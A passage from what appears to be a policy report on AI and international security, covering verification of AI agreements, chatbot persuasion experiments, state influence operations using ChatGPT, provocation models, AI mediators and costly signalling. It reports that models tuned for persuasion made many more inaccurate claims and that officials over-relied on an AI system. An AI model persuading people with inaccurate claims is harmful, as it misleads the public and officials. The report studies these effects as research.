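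Most proposals also regulate a proxy for the danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that nobody understands dangerous AI well enough to ban it directly, so inspectors would look for large training runs. They could still miss new capabilities, because, as Daley notes, letting a finished model reason for longer can add them without any new training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests cameras, visits to suspect sites and checks for hidden rooms, but warns that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small clusters.

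A durable halt would also have to cover research on algorithms, which needs fewer chips and leaves fewer traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on such research, including protection for whistleblowers and reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use, and others may prove undesirable.

New chip production is the most promising thing to verify because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, or stop production. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include on-site inspectors, but only two would cap chip production, the measure that would slow or stop Gan's clock.

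Self-reporting chips will take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough are in use. If leading chip firms began now, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That would be just in time for the pause in Plan A, but an agreement in 2029 would have to start with inspectors, cameras and power meters.

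## Persuasion: moving publics, officials and rival leaders

A government that has negotiated an agreement it can check still has to get it accepted at home. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Leaders who want to arm or fight also need support, including money from the legislature, bases from allies and the cooperation of their own officials. Winning support can take months, and leaders who fail often have to drop the plan. The need to persuade therefore hinders both military build-ups and restraint.

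### Writing, reaching and convincing

A government that wants its citizens to accept a limit on missile launchers has to write the case for it, get busy people to read it, and change readers' minds. With AI, the writing takes almost no time or money, but AI has helped much less with the other two tasks.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) report spending $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk with a chatbot, which produced 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68 including computing, and would still have cost $3.63 if the AI had been free.

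In Chen and colleagues' first survey experiment, a chatbot and a video of a human advocate each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. From this, they estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, depending on how a campaign recruits people, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

That comparison favors the chatbot because it assumes that videos work only 1% as well in real life as in a survey, the lowest guess among 12 experts, while chatbots work just as well as in a survey. The median expert guessed 14% for videos. If 14% applied to both, persuading a voter would cost about $7 with videos and $526 with the chatbot advertisement. The true gap should be smaller, because people who choose to talk to a chatbot probably pay more attention than people waiting for an advertisement to end, but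 the claim that chatbots are cheaper depends on these assumptions about real-life effectiveness.

Chatbot persuasion is limited most by how few people will talk to the chatbot. When the advertisement offered $1 for taking part, 8,253 people saw it and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, or one for every 2,300 people who saw it.

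### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on how talking to a chatbot affects people's political views. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

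A conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Of the eight instructions given to the models, the most effective was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Personalising the arguments with information about each participant added less than half a point on average.

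A state also doesn't need the largest models. Ten times as much training computation made models only about 1.6 points more persuasive. One small open model improved from about 6 points to 9 when a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at every turn. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When a later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

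Elections are a harder test, because many voters already have firm views of the candidates. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports on a study by Lin and colleagues, published in Nature in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in the 2024 election. On a 100-point scale, Harris supporters moved almost 4 points towards Trump, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. The effects were weaker a month later, and the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, opinions moved by about 10 points. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not apply to real campaigns. Chatbots can probably shift opinions more on an unfamiliar arms agreement than on a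 choice between Trump and Harris.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated part of this work with seven newer models and 19,145 participants. Chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, although the video estimate came from an earlier study. The finding about facts held up less well. The same instruction to make many factual claims slightly increased the effect of Claude and Grok but cut GPT-4.1's from 17 points to 13, so it does not reliably make every model more persuasive.

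### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set AI a harder test than beating a short video. It compared AI with people who persuade others for sport or for a living. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

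| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. So writing quickly and at length also makes AI more convincing, at least when somebody is willing to read that much.

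The persuasive effect of conversations with AI fades. In the 2025 British experiments, it fell to between 36% and 42% of its original size in the first month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A government that relies on such conversations would have to keep repeating them.

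Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Telling the AI to give facts about the issue was among the most effective instructions for changing opinions, but the least effective of the eight for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. AI may therefore help turn quiet supporters into active ones, though signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a march.

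All these studies used paid participants, and the conversations with debaters and canvassers lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few citizens will talk to a government's chatbot for that long unless it is one they already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a state that controls a popular chatbot's answers can reach its users without buying advertisements.

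### What state influence operations have achieved

Much of the public evidence about states' use of AI for propaganda comes from OpenAI, which reports on accounts it has banned. It rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far they spread but not whether they changed anyone's mind.

| Operation and date of report | What the operators produced | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|
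| China-linked, on US tariffs, June 2026 | Posts and cartoons | Category 1, almost no real engagement |
| Iranian, October 2026 | Nearly 100 articles under seven false names | Category 4, about a dozen news outlets |
| Russian, October 2026 | A false think tank and forged leaks | Category 5, public comments by politicians |

An early OpenAI report found nothing above Category 2, according to The Decoder, so the reach of the most successful operations has grown, though it is less clear that AI is responsible.

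CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that Russian operators set up a Social Research Center in Latin America. Its local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, interviewed experts and wrote reports. According to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, OpenAI said that the operation had in one case fed public tensions between Ukraine and Poland, and that the operators used AI mainly to draft internal reports. The operation therefore depended heavily on real people with local credibility, whom AI had not replaced.

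The Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed in February 2026 also took a lot of labour. It appeared to involve hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts (Lyngaas, *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT*, 2026), and OpenAI called it "resource-intensive" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). A Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT to keep a diary of the campaign. He also asked it to plan an attack on the reputation of Sanae Takaichi, Japan's incoming prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but hostile hashtags appeared online anyway.

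AI saves these operators some work beyond writing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked for code to log in to several social media platforms and manage interactions on them. But both China-linked campaigns in that report gained little or no authentic engagement, according to CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection*. The Iranian operators' comments also drew little response, and they reached more people by pitching articles to editors.

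The operators' claims of success are unreliable. The Russian group asked ChatGPT to find incidents it could take credit for, even if it had not been involved. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports appeared to inflate results with misleading calculations. By making text easier to produce, AI may have helped the operators persuade their funders more than the public.

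OpenAI's evidence covers only operators who used its own models and were caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says operators may use different models for different parts of their work. More effective campaigns may have gone unnoticed, but the known cases give no reason to assume that a large output has a large effect.

### How a provocateur can start a conflict

The tension between Ukraine and Poland is an example of a third party stirring up trouble between two states. Baliga and Sjöström explain in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* how a third party can do this even when everyone knows what it wants.

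Two leaders, A and B, each choose a hawkish action, such as mobilising troops, or a dovish one. Acting hawkishly has a cost c, which differs between leaders and which the other leader cannot see. A leader's payoffs are:

| Own action | Other is hawkish | Other is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | −c | μ − c |
| Dovish | −d | 0 |

Here μ is the gain from being aggressive towards a peaceful rival, and d is the loss from being peaceful towards an aggressive one. If the other leader acts hawkishly with probability p, a leader does the same when

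c ≤ μ + (d − μ)p.

When d is larger than μ, fear makes both sides more aggressive, as in a stag hunt.

Suppose μ = 2, d = 6, and each leader's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A leader with a cost below 2 is always hawkish, and one with a cost above 6 is always dovish. Those in between are moderates, who become hawkish if they are afraid enough. With no third party, the cutoff x solves x = 2 + 4(x/10), so a leader is hawkish when their cost is below 3.33. Each leader is therefore hawkish a third of the time, and both are dovish 44% of the time.

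We can now add a provocateur in A's country, such as an intelligence service that wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. It knows A's cost and can only send a public message. It would rather not alarm B, so it sends a provocation only when that will turn a dovish A into a hawk. B knows this, so it takes the message as a sign that A is about to become hawkish, and becomes hawkish too unless its own cost is above 6. A becomes hawkish because it expects that reaction.

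| | No provocateur | Provocateur stays silent | Provocateur sends the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that A is hawkish | 33% | 38% | 100% |
| Chance that B is hawkish | 33% | 35% | 60% |

Silence also makes things slightly worse, because B can infer from it that A is not one of the moderates whom a provocation would have turned hawkish. Most of those moderates would have been peaceful if left alone. Overall, the chance that both leaders are dovish falls from 44% to 36%, and the chance that both are hawkish rises from 11% to 18%.

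Baliga and Sjöström apply this to India and Pakistan. They describe the militants who attacked Mumbai in 2008 as sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. Pakistan's president wanted better relations with India at the time.

A message can also calm one side. If μ is larger than d, the game resembles Chicken, in which fear of an aggressive rival makes a leader back down. A provocateur then has no influence, but a pacifist in A's country does. A peace rally there signals that A will back down, which makes B more aggressive and leads A to give way. Because the leaders move in opposite directions, the rally may or may not make peace more likely.

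### What cheaper messages do in the model

Sending the message costs nothing in the basic model, so making messages easier to write has no effect. When Baliga and Sjöström add a cost, the provocateur still sends the message as long as the cost is below what it gains. In the example, a provocateur that values A's aggression at 1 for its own sake gains 3.9. Cutting the cost of a provocation from 3 to 0.1 changes nothing, because this provocateur would have sent the message anyway, but cutting it from 5 to 0.1 leads it to send a message it would otherwise have withheld.

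If a provocateur misjudges A, A may stay dovish while B arms, which is the worst result for the provocateur. Knowing what A's leader privately thinks makes that mistake less likely. AI that could infer this, a possibility that Pruet and colleagues raise, would therefore add more to the danger of provocation than AI that writes slogans.

A flood of messages might even weaken provocations. If thousands of accounts post threats whatever A's leader is like, B learns nothing about A from them, and the chance of peace returns to 44%. But a convincing forgery, such as a recording of A's defence minister ordering an attack, could frighten B even if the provocateur knew nothing about A. Baliga and Sjöström note that provocateurs gain power when the other side cannot clearly distinguish their actions from those of the country's leaders.

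Public anger can also make a leader more likely to respond hawkishly. Suppose B's leader gains 1 in popularity by responding hawkishly to a provocation. The cutoff then rises from 6 to 7, and the chance of a hawkish response from 60% to 70%. An influence campaign that enrages B's voters can therefore make conflict more likely without deceiving B's leader.

### Consent for war and consent for compromise

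Some of the security leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that governments would use AI to manipulate information at scale and drive a population to war. On this view, the need for public consent restrains governments from going to war, and AI weakens that restraint by making persuasion easier. The opposite argument is that leaders often want a compromise but cannot win support for it at home, and that AI could help them explain it.

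The experiments give no reason to think that AI is inherently better at arguing for war than against it. In their second experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le had chatbots argue against each participant's view, and the results were mostly similar for both sides of an issue. But neither experiment was about war, where fear and loyalty may matter more than facts.

The effect of a campaign fades quickly, which somewhat favours war over treaties. Suppose 46% of voters support an attack, 46% support a treaty, and a campaign for either adds 8 points at first, of which about 1 remains after ten months. If the legislature votes next week, either proposal has 54% support. An attack may then begin at once, and a later change of opinion cannot undo it. A treaty that takes ten months to ratify would have only about 47% support by then unless the campaign continued, and a future government might withdraw from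 it.

A campaign of that size is unrealistic if fewer than one person in a hundred accepts an invitation to talk. It is more plausible where a government controls both the popular chatbots and the news, but such a government usually needs less consent. Even in democracies, leaders can order a short strike without a vote, so the need to persuade people constrains them more in a long war that requires money and recruits.

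The petition results suggest that AI is good at getting sympathisers to act, which could somewhat help leaders who seek compromise. A leader trying to get a treaty through the Senate may gain more from supporters who write to their senators than from new converts. Opponents of the treaty can use AI in the same way, so the advantage goes to whichever side has more supporters who have not yet acted.

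### Rival messages, distrust and officials

If both sides use AI, their efforts may partly cancel out. Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?* describes how American broadband companies arranged for millions of fraudulent comments to be sent to a regulator in 2017, and a 19-year-old student responded with millions of his own. The persuasion experiments do not measure this canceling effect because each participant heard from only one side, so their effect sizes probably overstate what one campaign achieves in a contested debate.

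Opposing persuasion campaigns are also less likely to cancel each other out between countries than within one. ChatGPT is not officially available in China, but Chinese operators can still reach it and post on American platforms. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that even with equal access, the companies that build the models could tilt a debate by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for.

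Distrust limits the reach of AI political outreach more than its persuasiveness. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about hypothetical political outreach. People found it less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it came from an AI than from a human campaigner, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. Yet in the 2025 experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

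People are also poor at spotting errors. In the contest with debaters, the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants thought that partner had lied. If people respond by distrusting everything, they will also doubt honest governments, for example when one publishes real evidence that a rival has broken an agreement.

Officials and rival leaders are harder to reach with mass messages than the public, because they have their own advisers and secret reports. Agencies can also easily dismiss comments that all say the same thing, but Schneier on Security argues that AI weakens this defence by making each comment specific and relevant. By one 2025 estimate, a fifth of submissions to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau already involved AI. Congressional staff also use AI to deal with letters from constituents.

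Facts may also be less effective with leaders than with survey participants. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that the obstacle to getting officials to take AI seriously was a "visceral belief gap", not a lack of information. But knowing a subject gave participants in the contest with debaters only modest protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These results don't show how a minister with a career at stake would respond, but they are a reason not to assume that well-informed people are immune.

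Influence operations can get past officials' defences by looking like sources that officials already use. The Russian think tank did this, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. A false report may have more effect when a few politicians repeat it than when it appears in thousands of posts that people ignore.

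An AI has no difficulty reaching an official who asks it for advice. At Central Command, some staff reportedly relied too much on Maven before the strike on Minab, although the system was not built to persuade them. That case shows that officials may rely heavily on such a system, but not how far a chatbot's advice would change a decision about war or a treaty. One danger is that the advice may be inaccurate. In the most persuasive settings that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues identified, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven were inaccurate. A minister who received such advice shortly before a vote would need staff with time to find the errors.

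## Bargaining and commitment: making promises that hold

A government with support at home for an agreement still has to reach one with its rival. The two sides must find terms that both prefer to no deal, and each must believe that the other will keep them. AI could save much of the work of finding terms. That belief is harder to create because it depends on what each side will want to do later, which faster talks do not change.

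### Finding terms

Suppose A and B disagree about missile launchers near A's border and about fishing rights. Out of 100 points, A gives 70 to the launchers and 30 to the fishing rights, and B does the reverse. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 50. If A gets its way on launchers and B on fishing, each gets 70. This trade is easy to see with two issues, but 20 issues with three possible settlements each allow about 3.5 billion packages, and negotiators will discuss only a few of them. Software could search far more if somebody tells it what each side wants.

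In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines a society that runs on such searches. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Everyone would have an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. The agent of a family whose child has asthma would charge diesel trucks for using the street, and each truck's agent would work out whether to pay or take another route. Nobody would need a general ban, because transaction costs would be close to zero, as in Coase's hypothetical world without them.

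Even when bargaining takes little effort, one homeowner can hold out for an absurd price if a developer needs the consent of a whole street. Krier suggests that each homeowner privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and that software turn the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price. But if everyone has to agree, the homeowner with the highest minimum sets that price and can gain by raising it.

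Shahidi and colleagues point out that people often settle because their time is scarce, whereas an AI agent can hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. Two governments could use agents to explore hundreds of packages before their ministers meet. They might also settle later, since they have less reason to compromise when continuing to negotiate takes little of their officials' time. Shahidi and colleagues also suggest that agents could agree in advance to ask every permitted question, so that asking reveals nothing. A job applicant could then learn about maternity leave without seeming to plan on taking it, and a government could learn what its rival would offer it to close a base without hinting that it was considering doing so.

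Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how such a negotiation might work. Each side briefs its own AI delegate, and the delegates talk through a neutral AI mediator, which hears both sides' secrets and proposes deals without revealing them. This would reduce private information about strength and resolve, one of Fearon's two causes of war, but each side would still have an incentive to lie. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. A would accept as little as 40, B would let A have up to 60, and the mediator splits the difference at 50. If A claims that it needs at least 55, the mediator proposes 57.5. If B also exaggerates and says it can concede only 45, the mediator finds no deal, even though both sides would have accepted 50. Forethought acknowledges that, by known impossibility theorems, no mediator can always make honesty each side's best strategy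 without missing some deals that would benefit both.

Forethought also says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist yet, and warns that the same tools could help companies fix prices or help a small group plan a coup.

### What AI mediators have achieved

The best-known early experiment tested the "Habermas Machine". Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained an AI to read a group's opinions, draft a statement that the group could share, and revise it after criticism. Across 5,734 participants, people modestly preferred its statements to those of human mediators, in 56% of cases according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. People's views often moved closer together in groups with the AI mediator, but disagreement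 did not fall in groups without a mediator.

Agreeing on a statement is easier than settling a quarrel over money. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with an angry customer, who was in fact an AI. The customer said the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller said the customer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. Some pairs had no mediator, some had an AI mediator, and some had another member of the public as mediator.

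The two sides have room to trade. On average, the sellers gave 39 of their 100 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to getting the customer's review removed, while the customer gave 57 points to the refund and 14 to keeping the review. A deal in which the seller gives a full refund and the customer removes the review is therefore worth 87 points to the two together, compared with 53 if there is no refund and the review stays up. The AI mediators suggested significantly more trades of this kind than the human mediators and did more to reduce negative emotion. They also seemed to produce better joint results where the two sides' priorities differed most, but that effect was only marginally significant.

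The human mediators were novices, so the experiment does not show that AI would outperform a professional diplomat. The mediators could also see how many points each side gave to each issue, information that rival governments hide.

When AI agents negotiate for both sides, the side with the better agent may get the better deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that in a simulated consumer market, different models got very different deals for their users, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. A government with the weaker agent would have good reason to insist on human negotiators.

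None of these experiments tested whether people keep a deal after making it. The jersey dispute ended as soon as both sides accepted.

### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

The commitment problem is worst when the balance of power is about to shift. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. B is developing AI that will make it much stronger by next year. A war costs each side 20, and the winner takes everything that remains to be divided. A would have a 90% chance of winning this year but only 30% next year.

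1. If A attacks now, it expects 0.9 × 200 − 20 = 160, and B expects 0.1 × 200 − 20 = 0.
2. Both would prefer a peaceful deal in which A gets all of this year's 100 and 70 of next year's. A would have 170 and B 30.
3. Next year, however, B could fight and expect 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50. It would do that rather than accept the 30 it had agreed to, so A can count on 50 next year at the very most.
4. The most A can expect from peace is therefore 100 + 50 = 150. That is less than 160, so A attacks.

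Both sides know all these figures, and nobody is bluffing. The war still destroys 40 that they could have shared.

Making negotiation free would not prevent this war. If talks cost A 5, peace is worth at most 145 to it, and removing that cost raises the figure only to 150. An AI mediator could find the split of 170 and 30 within a second, but B would still break the agreement. Removing the cost of talks would prevent war only if the shift in power were slightly smaller, leaving A with a 40% to 45% chance of winning next year. At 42%, for example, peace would be worth up to 157 to A with the cost and 162 without it, and that difference would decide between war and peace.

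Krier concedes that rulers create the same problem inside a country, because nobody stands above them to enforce a promise not to abuse their power later. He hopes that public prices and automated audits would make abuse more embarrassing. His agents also rely on courts, which would make the trucking company pay the fee its agent had agreed to. Forethought proposes AI arbitrators to settle disputes cheaply, but their rulings also need a court or a contract that enforces itself. There is no such court between states, so each state must have more to lose by breaking a promise than by keeping it.

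### Four kinds of costly signal

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States, if it were about to pull far ahead in AI, could make a believable promise not to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten other countries' survival. Such an advantage would let it get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI can provide one, but a rival that expected the United States to gain one might attack first.

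They take four kinds of costly signal from the literature on international relations. The signals differ in when the state pays and whether its later conduct affects the bill:

| Signal | When the state pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public vow to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Spending on research to make AI models obey a published rule about sovereignty |
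| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research every year |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Placing AI chips in a country that can seize them |

A version of their model with invented figures shows why the differences matter. The United States may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. Each side would lose 20 in a preventive war. An aggressive United States would gain 50 by exploiting its advantage, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

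Suppose the government bears a sunk cost of 15 to show good faith. An aggressive government would do the same, because it would avoid the war and still net 50 − 15 = 35. Only a sunk cost above 70 would deter it, because it would then do better by accepting a war and losing 20. But a cost that high would also deter a restrained government, which would rather lose 20 in a war than bear it. So no sunk cost can distinguish the two, and instalment costs fail for the same reason.

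Now suppose the United States loses 60 only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive government would get 50 − 60 = −10 from exploiting its advantage, so it keeps its promise. The rival can therefore trust the promise without knowing what sort of government it faces. Tying hands and reducible costs can both work this way, as long as the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise.

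### Why the penalty may be too small

Breaking a public promise to an adversary carries a small penalty. American voters may not punish a president for it, especially if the country seems to benefit, and other states may be too weak to retaliate. Patell and Guest suggest raising the penalty by giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert operations.

Losing chips deposited abroad would be a more concrete penalty. The United States could keep using the chips remotely while they stayed there, so the deposit would never need an end date. With an ordinary deposit, an aggressive government could wait for repayment and then attack. But the chips might become too small a stake. If AI made the American economy ten times as large, losing the same deposit would hurt about a tenth as much. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows or, more speculatively, depositing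 things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

The United States might also take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as an attack on the rival began, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once. This assumes the host would dare to defy a state with overwhelming power, which is doubtful if the host is within that state's easy reach.

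A promise also has to survive a change of government. Suppose the rival would lose 200 if the United States exploited its advantage, and would still lose 20 by fighting a preventive war. It attacks if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 20/200, or 10%. Even if the current government is restrained, a chance above 10% that the next one will be aggressive is therefore enough to cause a war, unless the penalty for breaking the promise would deter the new government too.

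Patell and Guest use the same threshold to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that although reassurance is very difficult when a rival is sure of the worst, several weak measures together may be enough when it is uncertain. A rival has reason to attack only if a decisive advantage is possible, the United States gets it and the United States would then use it. If the rival puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 40%, the combined chance is 12%, which is above the threshold, so it attacks. If modest signals lower the last figure to 30%, the combined chance falls to 9% and it waits. The conclusion seems right, but by the same arithmetic a technical breakthrough that raised the first two figures could undo years of reassurance.

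They also consider making aggression impossible instead of expensive. AI models could refuse to help with it, or weapons could be built to fire only after an enemy attack. Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and a rival would have to verify that no other models or weapons existed. A model that refused to design weapons might still do research that somebody else turned into a weapon.

### When AI makes a signal cheap

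A costly signal is informative because an insincere sender would lose too much by sending it. The economist Michael Spence described this for job markets in 1973. If able workers find it easier than others to get a degree, employers can learn something about a worker's ability from the degree, even if the course teaches nothing useful.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happened to one such signal when AI arrived. They studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com from 2021 to 2024, each containing a price and a short letter. They used a language model to score how closely each letter fitted the job, from 0 to 18, and click records to estimate how long the worker had spent on it.

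Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job successfully. A letter one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. By 2024, that figure had fallen to about $15. Letters also varied more in tailoring by then, so the value of each point on the tailoring scale fell more steeply, from about $9 to $3. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time.

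Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found a similar decline on the same website. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the AI tool appeared. It fell even for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell the two kinds apart. Employers relied more on workers' track records instead, and the number of people hired did not noticeably change. In two field experiments, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters the most, but did not get them more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

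The same thing could happen in diplomacy. Suppose B can show that it is serious about an arms agreement by sending a 300-page plan for inspections. Writing the plan takes a sincere government 2 units of effort, because its experts have already thought the problem through, and an insincere one 8. Either would spend up to 5 units to be believed. Only a sincere government would send a plan, so A can believe B if it sends one. If AI cuts the effort by 90%, to 0.2 and 0.8 units, both kinds of government would send a plan. A could still learn from the plan's contents, but the fact that B sent it would no longer show that B is sincere.

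### Which diplomatic signals would survive

How much a signal suffers depends on what makes it costly:

| Source of the cost | Examples | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Detailed treaty drafts, long technical replies, personal letters | Large, because AI can do most of the writing |
| Money | Destroying missiles, leaving chips abroad | Small at first, but fast economic growth could make the sums trivial |
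| Risk | Withdrawing troops first, visiting an enemy's capital | Small, unless AI reduces the danger |

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, a loss that no software could have reduced. Egypt's president Anwar Sadat risked his alliances and his life by flying to Jerusalem in 1977. Most Arab states broke with Egypt after it made peace with Israel, and Egyptian soldiers opposed to his policies assassinated him in 1981.

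AI could weaken some signals that work because the sender accepts a risk. A country that pulls 20,000 soldiers back from a border shows trust in its rival if the soldiers would need two weeks to return. If autonomous drones could take their place within an hour, the withdrawal would expose the country to much less danger and so reassure its rival less.

Diplomacy should lose less than the job market did, because governments already discount most written assurances. Patell and Guest call private promises between diplomats "cheap talk", meaning that they are easy to make and so prove little. The loss is likely to be greater in technical talks, where a rival's willingness to assign its best scientists for months used to suggest that it was serious.

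Governments can make some signals require money or effort again. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to charge for each post or application to discourage floods of AI-written ones. Governments could ask for a deposit with a proposal, or require a minister to present it in person. They might also rely more on track records, as the employers did. That would favour governments with a long history of keeping agreements and make it harder for a new government to prove that it sincerely wanted to change course.

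### Programs that read each other

AI might also allow a kind of promise that people cannot make. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) analyzes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. One simple program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

Under the payoffs from the start of the report, each side gets 3 if both show restraint, 2 if both build up, and 4 if it builds up alone. If A and B both submit this program, each program finds that the other's code matches its own, so both sides show restraint and get 3. If B submits anything else in the hope of getting 4, A's program detects the difference and builds up, so B gets at most 2. Neither side gains by changing its program, so they cooperate even though they play only once and cannot punish cheating later.

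The solution is fragile, because one extra space in the code would make the programs differ. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) offers a rule that tolerates such differences. With a small probability, say 10%, the program restrains itself without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies that choice. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, but each layer has a 10% chance of being the last, so the process ends after ten layers on average. Both then restrain themselves. A rival that always builds up gets 4 one time in ten and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.2, which is less than the 3 it would get by restraining itself.

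States can't bind themselves as firmly as programs can, because a cabinet can override its software and the next election can replace the cabinet. A state could still hand a narrow decision to a sealed system, such as whether to release a deposit. If that system were a large language model, reading its code would reveal little about what it would do. The models in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear tests often changed their answers when asked the same question again.

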